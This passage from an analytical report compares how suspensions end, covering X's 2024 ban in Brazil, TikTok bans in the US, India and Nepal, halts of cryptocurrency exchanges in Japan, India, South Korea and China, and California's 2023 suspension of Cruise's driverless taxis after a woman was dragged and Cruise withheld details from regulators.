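In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X (formerly Twitter) to block certain accounts in a criminal investigation, then repeated the order with higher fines. On 17 August X announced it was closing its Brazilian office. Moraes (2024) treated the closure as a way to keep ignoring the courts, because Brazilian law requires a foreign company to keep a representative in the country who can receive legal papers. On 30 August he suspended X until it obeyed all outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative.

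The order suspending X in Brazil relied on a broad power in the code of civil procedure to enforce court decisions, and on the country's 2014 internet law, which lists temporary suspension as a penalty. On 2 September a panel of justices upheld the order and backed a daily fine of 50,000 reais, about $8,900, for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. One justice, Zanin (2024), added that the court should reconsider if the grounds for the suspension no longer applied.

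Moraes had meanwhile frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet provider, to cover X's fines. Starlink argued that it had nothing to do with the case and told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X. Carvalho (2024) reports in *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* that Starlink gave in within days. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts*, the court held that the two companies formed a "de facto economic group" and were both liable. The court took 18.35 million reais from them, about 11 million of it from Starlink, and released the accounts on 13 September.

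X then complied in pieces, and made its position worse along the way:

- On 18 September a change of servers made X reachable in Brazil again for about two days, and Moraes added a fine of 10 million reais.
- On 20 September X named a representative, the same woman who had left the job a month earlier.
- On 26 September, having blocked nine profiles, it asked to return. Moraes refused the next day because it had not paid all the fines.
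- On 4 October the Brazilian press reported that X had sent the money to the wrong bank account.
- On 8 October, with the full 28.6 million reais paid and the prosecutor general in favour, Moraes lifted the suspension.

A Gazeta do Acre (2024) breaks down the fines, and Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) describes the misdirected payment. Some internet providers took until 9 October to restore access.

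All the conditions were easy to check using a list of accounts, a commercial register and a bank statement. Moraes answered the first request in a day, and he could lift the order alone. X therefore took almost all of the 39 days to give in and find the right bank account. Moraes also never claimed that X was unsafe, so he didn't have to vouch for its safety when it returned.

Matteo Ceurvels, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, suggested in ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* that X gave in because Brazil was its third-largest market. He said of the advertisers that "the platform needs them more than they need it". Brazilian users were also moving to Bluesky, a smaller rival, and might not have come back.

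The suspension of Rumble, a video platform popular with American conservatives, also supports this explanation. Moraes ordered it on 21 February 2025 because Rumble had refused to remove an account and name a representative, according to International IDEA's *Brazil* (2025). The judge and the conditions were much the same as in the first case. But Rumble had already stayed out of Brazil for more than a year rather than obey its courts, so it knew it could do without the country. It sued Moraes in an American court, and Brazil was still blocking it months later.

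### TikTok in the United States

In April 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains that the law barred app stores and web hosts from carrying the app from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control of it. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. Congress never described the ban as temporary, but the law set a condition for the app's return, which makes the case comparable with the others. ByteDance could not meet that condition by changing the app, because Congress objected to the owner. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

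TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January. The outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who was to take office two days later, but the companies hosting the app faced penalties in the billions and didn't want to rely on that assurance. The next morning Trump posted on his social network that he would pause the law and protect companies that supported TikTok. Oracle and Akamai, which provide web services, brought the app back after about 14 hours (Allyn and Kim, 2025, *TikTok is back online in the U.S*). Trump wasn't yet president, and Senator Tom Cotton pointed out that even a president could not postpone a law already in force.

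Trump's post was enough assurance for Oracle, but Apple and Google were more cautious. They had removed TikTok from their stores on 18 January and restored it only on 13 February, 26 days later (ABC News' *TikTok returns to Apple and Google app stores* (2025)). In the meantime nobody could download or update the app, so when people could use TikTok again depended on whether they already had it on their phones.

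The law let the president grant one extension of up to 90 days if he certified to Congress that a sale was progressing. Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, first until April 2025, then until June, September and December. A fifth order, in September, gave the parties another 120 days to complete a sale and barred prosecutors from ever punishing companies for supporting TikTok in the interim (White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*). The first order cited no power in the law to suspend enforcement, according to an analysis from Vanderbilt Law School. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that the delays went against Congress's intent and would encourage presidents to disregard its laws.

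Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that the sale of TikTok's American business closed on 22 January 2026, the day before the last delay of the ban ran out. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each hold 15% of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. The venture controls American users' data and content moderation, and is to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. TikTok's global business still runs advertising and online shopping, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*.

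ByteDance had offered most of these safeguards years earlier. Under its 2023 proposal, Project Texas, it would have stored American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code, with Oracle as its partner. Fortune (2026) noted that the main difference in the final deal is who owns the company. Anyone who thinks the danger lay in Chinese ownership can reasonably consider that difference decisive. It is harder to judge whether the deal resolves concerns about the algorithm. The law forbids the new company to cooperate with ByteDance on running it, but the parties have not published their terms. PolitiFact quoted one assessment that the administration had negotiated the deal "in near total secrecy".

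Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but changed his mind in 2024. By July 2026, government lawyers had concluded that his administration could use the app despite a separate ban covering government devices, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), which was somewhat scornful of their reasoning.

The American ban on TikTok lasted 368 days, longer than Nigeria's ban, if counted from when the law took effect to the sale, but users lost access for less than a day. Governments usually lift a ban formally before service returns, sometimes months before. In this case, service returned about a year before the ban formally ended, because the government chose not to enforce the law.

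### India's interim order

India had banned TikTok once before. In April 2019 a court in Tamil Nadu, worried about pornography and child safety, ordered the government to have the app removed from Indian app stores. ByteDance said it was losing up to $500,000 a day. The court withdrew the order on 24 April, about a week after the removal, once TikTok had explained how it moderated videos.

India's lasting ban on TikTok began on 29 June 2020, two weeks after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a fight on the disputed Himalayan border. The information technology ministry blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, citing India's sovereignty and security. It used emergency rules that allow an interim order before the companies have had a hearing. The ministry then sent the companies a long list of questions about their data and ownership, which they answered. In January 2021, according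 to Indian press reports, it told them that the ban would be permanent. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, laid off most of its Indian staff that month. When some people in India found TikTok's website loading in August 2025, the government said that it had not unblocked anything.

When India banned TikTok, it was the app's largest market outside China, with about 200 million users, so ByteDance had a strong commercial reason to make concessions. But the government never published its conditions for lifting the ban, and ByteDance could not resolve an objection to its nationality by moderating videos. Other Chinese-linked products came back by changing who controlled them. Shein, a fashion app on the same list of 59 banned apps, returned in February 2025 through a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Reliance. The game PUBG Mobile, which India banned in September 2020, returned the following year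 under a new name after its South Korean owner took over publishing from the Chinese company Tencent. ByteDance has not made a comparable deal for TikTok in India, though it has made one in the United States.

### Nepal's four days

In late August 2025, Nepal's government gave social media companies seven days to register and name local contacts. Most did not, and on 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. TikTok had registered and remained available.

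Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption, and videos of the luxuries enjoyed by politicians' children had been spreading online. On 8 September large crowds marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and at least 19 people died. The government lifted the ban that night, though the companies had not met its conditions. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as protesters set fire to parliament. The death toll eventually passed 70.

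Nepal's 2025 social media ban triggered the protests more than it caused them, and ending it did not stop them. Nepal had blocked an app before without similar protests. In November 2023 a previous government banned TikTok, saying it damaged social harmony, and the ban lasted nine months, until Oli's new government reached an agreement with the company. Nepalis could still use Instagram, YouTube and Facebook during that ban, whereas the 2025 ban blocked almost all social media at once, including the services families used to call relatives working abroad.

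### What ends a block elsewhere

Researchers have studied why governments cut off apps and networks more than how long the cutoffs last. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including both blocks on single apps and complete cuts in internet access. Dozens were still in effect at the end of the year. Many governments never announce when a block begins or ends, so outside observers may have to measure how long it lasted.

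Shutdowns tied to a scheduled event tend to end predictably. Several countries cut mobile internet for a few hours at a time to stop cheating in school exams, and governments that block apps around an election often restore them within days of the result. The length of a block is much harder to predict when it begins as a dispute with one platform. Turkey blocked Instagram on 2 August 2024 and restored it eight days later, after the company agreed to act faster on content that Turkish law prohibits. In 2017 Turkey blocked Wikipedia, which had refused to remove articles that the government objected to. That block lasted 991 days and ended after the country's constitutional court ruled it unlawful. Instagram earns money from its Turkish users, but Wikipedia carries no advertising, so its owners had little financial reason to bargain.

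Pakistan banned TikTok four times between October 2020 and November 2021, for periods of a few days to about four months. Each time, a court or the regulator lifted the ban after TikTok promised to police indecent videos. Repeated bans look more like a way of renegotiating than a search for a solution, and a short ban can be followed by others.

A government may also give up because the block doesn't work. Russia ordered the messaging app Telegram blocked in April 2018, but Telegram kept changing its network addresses, and the authorities disrupted many unrelated websites as they tried to keep up. Russian officials kept using Telegram. The regulator lifted the ban in June 2020.

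*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that many users responded to China's block on Instagram in September 2014 by getting VPNs, which then led them to other banned sites. *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2014) argued that when Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones in January 2011, protests spread from Cairo's central square to many more places, partly because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. Both studies concern the first days after a service disappears, so they provide little evidence about a block that has lasted a year, when the keenest users have found a way round it and the others have moved on.

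### Does mass use shorten a ban?

The American media scholar Ethan Zuckerman made the best-known version of this argument in 2008 and called it the cute cat theory. A government faces little political backlash when it blocks a site that only activists use, but blocking one that millions use to share pictures of cats annoys people who had never thought about censorship. Some of them then join the activists.

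India did not restore TikTok, which had about 200 million users there, but they were only roughly one in seven of its 1.4 billion people. In Brazil, estimates for X range from 20 to 40 million users, or 9% to 19% of the population. Use was wider in the United States, where about 170 million people, half the population, used TikTok, and in Nepal, where Facebook alone had about 13.5 million users among 30 million people. These two countries had by far the shortest interruptions. The pattern gives some support to the theory that bans on widely used apps end sooner, but it comes from five well-known cases, and the Nigerian share could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

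Uganda's Facebook ban is a harder case for the theory. The government blocked Facebook in January 2021, days before an election, after the company had removed accounts linked to the ruling party. It restored the other social networks within weeks, but Facebook, one of the most popular, was still blocked more than four years later. Ugandans could use VPNs and other apps, and President Yoweri Museveni had a personal grievance against the company.

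Substitutes probably make a ban more likely to last, but they don't guarantee it. Within weeks of India's ban in June 2020, Indian companies were promoting copies of TikTok. Instagram launched its own short videos there in July, and YouTube followed in September. Creators began to rebuild their lost audiences, and fewer people were waiting for TikTok each month. Americans had better substitutes in January 2025, because Instagram and YouTube had spent more than four years improving theirs, but the American shutdown still ended within a day.

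A better explanation for that difference is who the users would have blamed. India's ban followed the deaths of soldiers, and a politician who demanded the return of a Chinese app would have faced public anger about the border. Many users supported the ban, and some had deleted the app themselves. In the United States, no comparable event had turned people against TikTok, and Trump believed the app had helped him with young voters. He could present himself as the man who saved it from a law his predecessor had signed.

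Mass use can also end a ban by making the company give in, as X did in Brazil. A large audience then shortens the ban without protecting anyone's speech, because the government gets what it asked for. The length of a ban does not indicate whether the government or the company gave in, and the two outcomes leave users with different services. Nepalis got back the same platforms they had lost, while X returned to Brazil without nine of its profiles.

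## Halts of cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange lets customers buy and sell digital currencies such as bitcoin, and usually holds their coins and cash. Unlike the suspension of a social media app, which users can replace with another, a halt can therefore cut customers off from their savings. Regulators have halted exchanges because customers' money was missing or at risk, because controls against theft or money laundering were weak, or because people might use the exchanges to move money out of the country.

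| Exchange | Halt began | Ended | Length | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincheck, Japan | 26 January 2018 | 30 October 2018 | 277 days | The exchange, under a new owner |
| FTX Japan | 10 November 2022 | 9 March 2023 | 119 days | Withdrawals but not trading |
| Exchanges in India | 6 April 2018 | 4 March 2020 | 698 days | Access to banks, slowly |
| Upbit, South Korea | Ordered in February 2025 for three months | Stayed by a court in March 2025 | Barely enforced, if at all | Nothing had stopped |
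| Exchanges in China | September 2017 | Never | Over nine years so far | Nothing |

Only the FTX Japan and Upbit orders are suspensions in the strict sense, because Coincheck stopped trading voluntarily and neither India nor China called its measures temporary.

### Coincheck and the exchanges that never came back

On 26 January 2018, hackers stole about ¥58 billion ($530 million) worth of the cryptocurrency NEM from customers of Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange that had kept the coins in an internet-connected wallet. Coincheck halted most trading the same day, according to Fortune's *Japan Seeks to Clean Up Cryptocurrency Markets After $530 Million Coincheck Heist* (2018).

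Japan had required exchanges to register since April 2017, but firms already in business could keep operating while the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the financial regulator, considered their applications. Coincheck was one of 16 such firms. On 29 January 2018 the FSA issued it an improvement order, which requires a firm to fix specified problems but does not close it. According to FinanceFeeds' *Japanese financial regulator issues business improvement order to Coincheck* (2018), Coincheck had until 13 February to establish the cause of the theft, respond to customers, strengthen its risk management and make clear who was responsible.

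FSA inspectors arrived on 2 February, and on 8 March the agency issued a second improvement order, requiring Coincheck to revise its management structure "drastically". Coincheck said it also had to make deep changes to its operations before it could restart trading or open new accounts, according to BloombergQuint's *Japan Expands Cryptocurrency Crackdown After Coincheck Hack*. Much like Tysabri's makers, Coincheck had already stopped and needed its regulator's approval to stay in business, so the FSA did not have to order a halt.

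Coincheck reopened in stages, starting with yen withdrawals on 13 February. On 12 March it restored some other services and began repaying about ¥46 billion to about 260,000 people who had lost NEM. Monex, a large online stockbroker, bought the company in April for ¥3.6 billion, and the founders left the board. Coincheck resumed accepting new customers and let people buy coins again on 30 October. The FSA registered it on 11 January 2019, 350 days after the theft.

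Monex's purchase of Coincheck resolved the FSA's objection to the old management, and the FSA already knew Monex as a licensed broker. But the change of ownership was not enough on its own. Monex still had to rebuild Coincheck's controls, and the exchange reopened more than six months after the sale. Coincheck's profits from the 2017 boom were probably just as important, because without them it could not have repaid its customers or attracted a buyer.

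Most of the smaller exchanges had neither large profits nor a buyer. On 8 March 2018, Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) ordered two of them, Bit Station and FSHO, to suspend business for a month. It had found that a senior Bit Station employee had used customers' bitcoin. Bit Station withdrew its application to register. The FSA suspended FSHO for another two months, then refused to register it in June as that suspension ended. Although the suspensions had fixed end dates, the firms still had to satisfy the regulator by then.

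The FSA eventually registered only three of the 16 firms. One was Minnano Bitcoin, which the agency had given until 14 May 2018 to improve its management (McIntosh 2018, *Japanese Financial Services Agency Slaps Minnano With Improvement Order*). Rakuten, an online retailer, bought it later that year, and the FSA registered it in March 2019. Some of the other 13 firms gave up before the FSA ordered them to stop, so not all 13 count as permanent suspensions. Even so, counting only Coincheck would make the crackdown look much gentler than it was.

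### FTX Japan and the money that was still there

The theft also led to a change in the law, and since May 2020 Japan has required exchanges to put customers' cash in a trust and keep at least 95% of customers' cryptocurrency in "cold" wallets, which are not connected to the internet. These rules were severely tested in November 2022, when FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges, collapsed. It had lent customers' money to an affiliated trading firm, which could not pay it back.

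FTX's Japanese subsidiary stopped withdrawals on 8 November 2022. Two days later the Kanto Local Finance Bureau, which supervises financial firms around Tokyo for the Financial Services Agency (FSA), ordered it to suspend business, keep assets in Japan and improve its operations (FSA, *Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc*, 2022). Shunichi Suzuki, the minister responsible, said the next day that the government wanted to stop customers' assets from flowing to FTX companies elsewhere, and he criticised FTX Japan for halting withdrawals without a clear explanation (FSA, *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi, Minister of Finance*, 2022). The parent company filed for bankruptcy in the United States within hours.

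FTX Japan's suspension was due to end on 9 December, but that day the bureau issued a new order lasting until 9 March 2023. The bureau could lift the order sooner if it confirmed that the company had a system for running the exchange properly, according to Finance Magnates' *Japan Extends FTX Suspension to March 2023, Orders Retention of Assets*. Because the first order had a time limit, the bureau had to decide after a month whether the halt was still needed. American law sets a shorter limit of ten business days on a single suspension of trading in a security.

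The order stopped new business but allowed FTX Japan to return customers' property. The company first had to build a way to do so. On 29 December FTX Japan (2022) announced that customers would open accounts at Liquid Japan, another exchange the group owned, then check their balances, move their assets there and withdraw them. An outside security audit was also under way. Withdrawals resumed at noon on 21 February 2023, 103 days after the first order and 16 days before the second was due to expire.

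BeInCrypto reported that the collapse had left more than a million customers elsewhere without access to an estimated $8 billion. The main bankruptcy began paying customers in February 2025, almost exactly two years after customers in Japan regained access to their money.

Most of this difference is explained by the separation of customers' assets from the firm's own. In a bankruptcy, customers whose money has been mixed with the firm's usually have to wait for repayment alongside its other creditors. FTX Japan's American lawyers advised that its customers' assets should not be part of the bankrupt company's estate because of how FTX Japan held them under Japanese law. The customers' money was also still there. The order to keep assets in Japan helped to protect it, but would have been of little use if the parent had already taken it.

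The suspension lapsed on 9 March 2023, but FTX Japan did not resume trading. The business improvement order remained in force, and the company told customers in its *Notice on Administrative Action* (2023) that trading would stay closed until it had made the necessary preparations. The Kanto Local Finance Bureau renewed only the order to keep assets in Japan, for three more months, because the parent company was still in bankruptcy. This narrower order protected customers, so the bureau no longer needed to suspend the business.

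### What the buyer wants

Coincheck's new owner brought back its exchange, but FTX Japan's new owner did not. bitFlyer, a rival Japanese exchange, completed its purchase of FTX Japan on 26 July 2024 and planned to use it to store cryptocurrency securely for clients (Sikder, 2024, *bitFlyer Swallows FTX Japan Whole*). FTX Japan, now called Custodiem, was still letting former FTX customers withdraw their money in March 2026 (Custodiem, 2026).

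Monex and Rakuten bought exchanges to enter the business, and both reopened or kept them. bitFlyer already had an exchange and had little use for a second one. The closure of DMM Bitcoin, another Japanese exchange, fits the same pattern. Thieves stole ¥48.2 billion of its customers' bitcoin in May 2024, and DMM Bitcoin suspended some services itself. The FSA issued an improvement order in September (Jiji Press, *Japan's DMM Gets Biz Improvement Order over Bitcoin Loss*, 2024). In December the company decided to close, and it later transferred its customers to SBI VC Trade, which already ran an exchange.

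These are only four cases, but UPS and FedEx made similar choices about their MD-11s. A regulator can allow a product to return, but the owner must also want to bring it back. Losing the exchange itself probably mattered little to customers of FTX Japan and DMM Bitcoin, since they got their assets back and could trade on other exchanges.

### India's central bank and the test of proportionality

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, told the banks and other firms it regulates to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies. Firms that already had such customers were given three months to end the relationship. An exchange without a bank account could not take rupees from customers or pay them out, although the order did not ban cryptocurrencies or close any exchange.

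Indian cryptocurrency exchanges challenged the Reserve Bank of India's order of 6 April 2018, which barred banks from serving cryptocurrency businesses. In July 2018 the Supreme Court refused to block the order while it considered the case. Zebpay, one of the largest exchanges, stopped trading in India that September, and Koinex closed in June 2019. The court struck the order down on 4 March 2020, 698 days after it was issued.

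The judgment by Ramasubramanian (2020), in *Internet and Mobile Association of India Versus Reserve Bank of India*, accepted most of the RBI's case. The RBI had the power to act, and could use it to prevent harm that had not yet happened. But the order had almost wiped out the exchanges, which have a constitutional right to carry on a trade, so it also had to be proportionate. Indian courts apply a four-part test:

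1. The measure must have a proper purpose.
2. It must have a rational connection to that purpose.
3. No less intrusive measure would do.
4. The importance of the aim must justify the limit on the right.

The RBI had considered the exchanges' suggested alternatives, which included minimum capital, insurance and stricter identity checks, only after the court told it to in August 2019, and it rejected them all. The judge declined to examine the RBI's reasons closely and relied instead on the lack of evidence of harm. The RBI needed to show "at least some semblance of any damage", but in five years or more it had not found that the exchanges had damaged any bank it regulated. It also kept insisting that it had not banned virtual currencies, and the government had two conflicting draft laws.

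The court's demand for evidence of damage is persuasive in this case because banks had served exchanges for years, long enough for problems to appear. The RBI could fairly object that a preventive measure is meant to work before damage occurs, and the court's reasoning would be much weaker against a halt imposed in the first week of a new danger. A proportionality test may therefore get stricter the longer a suspension lasts, since the authority has had more time to gather evidence and try milder measures.

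The court compared the order with a British measure that had cut off Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from London's financial markets. The UK Supreme Court struck down that measure too, by five votes to four, partly because the government could not justify singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk. British law made such an order lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approved it. The RBI's order had no such deadline, so the exchanges had to win in court to end it.

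Some banks still cited the Reserve Bank of India's 2018 order when they turned customers away after the court struck it down. On 31 May 2021, 453 days after the judgment, the Reserve Bank told them that the order was no longer valid.

### South Korea's stays

South Korea uses fixed-term suspensions as a punishment. In February 2025, its Financial Intelligence Unit, which polices money laundering, ordered a three-month partial suspension of Upbit, the country's largest exchange. It accused Upbit of dealing with unregistered foreign exchanges and failing to check customers' identities properly. The order barred only new customers from moving cryptocurrency into or out of Upbit, and would expire without Upbit having to meet any conditions.

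Dunamu, which runs Upbit, sued, and in March the court stayed the order, so the FIU could not enforce it during the case. On 9 April 2026 the court cancelled the order. The law allowed a suspension only for intent or gross negligence, and the judges found neither. They thought Upbit's checks on transfers under one million won (roughly $700) were not good enough to block every unregistered exchange, but the FIU had given no specific guidance on how to block them, according to Financial News' *Dunamu Wins Lawsuit to Overturn Business Suspension* (2026).

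The FIU appealed. At the first hearing on 29 October, it argued that a company of Upbit's size had knowingly neglected the problem (홍, 2026, *두나무·FIU 항소심 첫 변론…'미신고 사업자 거래 차단 의무' 공방*). The court set the next hearing for 3 December.

The FIU imposed similar sanctions on two other exchanges in the spring of 2026, and courts stayed both. A court stayed Bithumb's six-month partial suspension on 30 April. Coinone received a three-month partial suspension and a fine of 5.2 billion won for about 90,000 violations. Its suspension never took effect because Coinone sued two days before it was due to start. The court granted a longer stay on 29 May, reasoning that Coinone had lost money for four years and might never recover the new customers it would miss, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Halts Coinone's 'Partial Business Suspension' Sanction*.

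At a hearing on 25 November, Coinone's lawyers said that only about 0.23% of its roughly one million unidentified small transfers had turned out to go to unregistered exchanges. The FIU replied that Coinone had let transfers through merely because it could not identify the recipients. The judges said they would watch the Upbit appeal and set their next hearing for 17 February 2027 (임, 2026, *코인원 "두나무도 영업정지 처분 취소 받아"…法 "두나무 2심 지켜보겠다"*). The stay lasts until 30 days after their judgment, so even if Coinone loses, its three-month suspension is unlikely to begin before March 2027.

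Early stays were decisive in these cases because judgments came late. Upbit waited more than a year for its judgment, and without a stay its three-month suspension would have ended about ten months earlier. The Indian exchanges also won their case, but they had no stay, and some had closed by the time they won. A stay can also delay a deserved penalty. If the FIU is right about Upbit, Korea's largest exchange has avoided a deserved suspension for 21 months. However, the FIU fined Upbit's operator, Dunamu, 35.2 billion won in November 2025 for violations found in the same inspection. The court that granted the stay also noted that Upbit seemed to have tightened its own checks after the FIU's order.

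### China's closures

China's exchanges handled a large share of the world's bitcoin trading in early 2017, when the government was trying to stop money from leaving the country. After inspections by the central bank, the biggest exchanges halted bitcoin withdrawals in February while they improved their checks on customers. They resumed withdrawals about four months later, so at that point it seemed that firms could settle the dispute by fixing their controls.

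On 4 September 2017, China's central bank and six other agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling new digital currencies, and barred platforms from exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Local regulators then told the exchanges to close. BTCC, one of the oldest, stopped trading on 30 September, and Huobi and OKCoin ended trading against the yuan a month later. The authorities set no end date or conditions for reopening, and none of the exchanges brought a court challenge like the one in India.

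Huobi and OKCoin moved their business abroad and kept serving Chinese customers from there. In September 2021, ten Chinese agencies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, including services that foreign exchanges provided to people in China. By then the companies had built large businesses outside the country and had less reason to bargain for a return.

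## The suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis

On 24 October 2023, California suspended the permits that let Cruise, a self-driving car company controlled by General Motors (GM), run cars without drivers. Like China's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, Cruise could still operate elsewhere, but within three days it had stopped driverless service in every other city too. It never restarted the service, and GM gave up on the business 413 days after the suspension.

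### The crash and what officials saw

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after one.

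The first news reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them and showed reporters a clip that ended just before the Cruise car reached the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had dragged her. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise began briefing officials later that morning, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

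Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and to answer any questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves.

| Officials | What they saw on 3 October | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | A video that stopped at the car's first impact | Later the same day |
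| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars | Disputed | 13 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times | 3 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | Nothing | 19 October |

Cruise blamed a poor internet connection for trouble showing the video at the first two briefings. The connection worked properly for the San Francisco agencies, and one of their officials soon asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV would probably have asked the same question as the San Francisco official if it had seen the end of the video.

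Most of the Cruise employees who attended the DMV briefing recalled playing the full video. One agreed with the DMV that it had not been played in full, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. When the DMV asked for the complete footage, Cruise first showed officials a nine-minute compilation that left out the camera angles that captured the dragging most clearly. Officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

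### Two kinds of legal ground

The California DMV suspended two Cruise permits, one for offering driverless cars to the public and one for testing them. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds, two for each permit. In each pair, one ground concerns how the cars drove and the other, as the DMV applied it, concerns what Cruise told officials.

| Permit | Unsafe operation | Withheld or misrepresented information |
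|---|---|---|
| Public service | The cars were not safe for the public's operation | Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety |
| Driverless testing | Public safety required an immediate suspension | An omission by Cruise had created an unreasonable risk |

The DMV argued that Cruise's silence was itself a danger because it kept officials from judging in time whether the cars were safe. The argument was reasonable, since the DMV relied mainly on the company's own recordings to see what a driverless car had done, whereas mechanics could inspect the 737-9's bolts directly.

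The timing suggests that Cruise's candour mattered to the DMV's decision. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it suspended the permits, a long time to wait if it saw the driving fault alone as an emergency. It may have been investigating. But at a meeting on 16 October its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a week later a political consultant warned the company that the department was furious. On the morning of 24 October, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, telephoned the DMV's director to ask for an alternative to suspension, and the DMV issued the order that same morning.

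### What return would have required

The order had no end date. Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. It could demand a hearing within 60 days, but a request would not pause the order. The DMV also sent Cruise eight questions and would not consider reinstating the permits until the company answered them. Five concerned the crash and the repair, including a root cause analysis and evidence that the changes had been tested. The other three required Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete, unedited data at first, describe what it had changed to ensure it would in future, and hand over everything it had given NHTSA.

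On 2 November, nine days after the order, Cruise filed a recall of 950 cars and reported a software update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary. Cruise took far longer to explain its own conduct because it first had to find out what its staff had known and said, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel took three months to investigate.

The DMV could not settle everything alone. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the DMV and the CPUC had overlapping powers over driverless cars. The CPUC had its own complaint about what Cruise had told it, and NHTSA had also opened an investigation.

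### The law firm's findings and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. But it found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive officials. Its best argument was that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA the day after the crash and played it to the San Francisco agencies, so hiding it from the DMV would have made little sense.

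Some evidence points the other way. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had been relieved when the DMV missed the dragging, and one of them remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reported that GM hoped admitting to the failures would help get its cars back on the road.

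Three penalties followed in 2024:

- In June the CPUC approved a settlement of $112,500. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the fine could have reached $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024).
- In September NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging, as *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) recounts.
- In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if it breaks the terms.

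In the criminal case, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion ten months earlier. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because the charge concerned a written report drafted by a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial. Even so, people at Cruise knew about the dragging, which any regulator would want to know about, and left regulators to discover it themselves.

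The three fines cost Cruise far less than being off the road did. GM lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, so the fines together came to less than an average day's losses.

### Back with human drivers, then closed

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its staff. Eleven employees involved in the briefings also left. In April 2024 Cruise sent cars back to Phoenix with people driving them, and in May it began testing its software there with a safety driver ready to take over. It did the same in Dallas and Houston that summer, and in September it returned to two cities south of San Francisco.

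Cruise's return to California did not require the DMV to relax its order, because the suspension had never covered the company's permit for testing with a safety driver. The return is therefore weak evidence about whether the DMV was close to lifting the suspension.

On 10 December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market. It moved the technology into driver assistance for ordinary cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, kept operating in San Francisco throughout the suspension, and by autumn 2024 it was providing about 150,000 paid rides a week across several cities.

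The DMV never reinstated Cruise's driverless permits. The taxis, like the MD-11s that UPS retired and the Ixchiq vaccine, were abandoned during their suspension.

### Uber after the death in Arizona

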